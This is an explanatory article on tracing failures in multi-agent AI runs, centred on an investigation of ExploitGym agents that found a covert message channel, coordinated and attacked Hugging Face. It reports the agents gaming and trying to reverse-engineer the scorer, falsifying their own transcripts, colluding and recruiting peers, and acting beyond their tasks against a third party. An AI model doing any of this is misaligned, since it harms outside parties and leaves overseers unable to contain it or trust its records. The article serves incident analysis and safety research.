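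The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs with each agent's inputs, instructions and tools, along with a working copy of the system. Even with this information, the experts who labelled the runs didn't always agree at first. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step.

Automated attribution found the right step in 16% to 17% of runs from outputs alone and in 28% to 30% from the full record, depending on the method. Removing only the inputs from the full record lowered accuracy to 18% or 19%, so most of the benefit came from knowing what each agent had seen. Letting the software rerun parts of the system to test possible answers raised accuracy from 30% to 33%, or about six more runs. These tests used older models than Zheng and colleagues' study did, so the effect of fuller records is more informative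 than the scores.

Early mistakes remained hard to find even with more information. In Magentic-One's runs, software found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it was in the first third. The low early accuracy matters because most of that system's failures began early.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Finding the decisive step doesn't reveal what an agent was trying to achieve. Motive became an important question in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

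METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem mainly to have wanted to understand the scorer, the software that would decide whether they had passed, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

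OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. The investigators estimate that these transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts have small gaps. OpenAI said it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't search its systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI wrote its own report, partly based on the investigators' findings, and they didn't see it before publication.

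The best evidence about the motive is the order of events. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They would have had no reason to continue if they had only wanted the answers.

These agents continued because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they expected it to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other runs on Hugging Face. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended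 way.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts in this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. This false belief could still have been their motivating reason, just as Othello acts on his belief in an infidelity that never happened.

How the agents spent their time also fits this explanation. METR believes that most of the message board activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into ways of fooling the evaluation.

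### How strong the evidence is

METR gives no probability for its conclusion and describes its answers as preliminary. It is less confident than it would be about a simpler incident, mainly because there was too much material for three people to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but couldn't rule it out.

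In at least 96 transcripts, the agents also falsified parts of the record by making the log show a different action from the one they had taken. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they always said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people.

A chain of thought can leave out what really influenced a model, but these agents wrote openly about cheating, so they don't seem to have been hiding their aims there. Still, 700 agents giving the same reason is much weaker evidence than 700 people doing so, because the agents' statements aren't independent. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, and they were reading the same messages.

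The investigators also lack the kind of evidence that was convincing in the Krafton case, where the company carried out the plan from the chats. The agents' aim would be clearer if they had used what they learned from Hugging Face to disguise their cheating. But many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. This may be partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer, but the shutdown makes it hard to tell.

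### Other explanations

A simpler explanation, suggested by a reader commenting on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. This is compatible with the investigators' conclusion if understanding the scorer was a step towards passing. But many agents believed the task itself was impossible and tried to make it look as if they had completed it, so their final goal seems to have been a passing score rather than a completed task.

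The group's aim may also differ from an individual agent's reason for joining. More than 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared effort, and they tended to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so some may have been following what they took to be instructions, with little interest in the scorer.

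Some agents even took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. But the agents recruiting them often looked for ones that were nearly out of time, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. An agent in that position risked very little by helping, so its participation is weak evidence that it cared about the group more than its own score.

Different agents may also have wanted different things from Hugging Face. One of the main organisers hoped the company's systems were connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. We would expect this if it wanted the connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have just run out of time.

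Researchers could separate some of these explanations by guaranteeing an outcome, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. They could tell agents in a similar but properly isolated test that the scorer accepts any correct flag. If the agents then stopped looking for information about the scorer, they had probably been looking for it in order to pass. If they kept helping others after securing their own pass, collaboration would be a better explanation. Researchers would have to use another model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, unless OpenAI reactivated the one behind most of the attack.

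### From the motive to the root cause

Even if the investigators are right about the motive, the root cause could lie elsewhere. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, so on one definition the first error was including those tasks. On a definition based on missed chances to recover, it might be OpenAI's decision to let experiments restart on 7 July. OpenAI had begun investigating a security problem two days earlier. It had paused some evaluations and replaced the software involved, which erased an older message board, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. The restart didn't make the attack inevitable, since the agents could still have refused to take part.

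The agents' willingness to join must also have come partly from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question.
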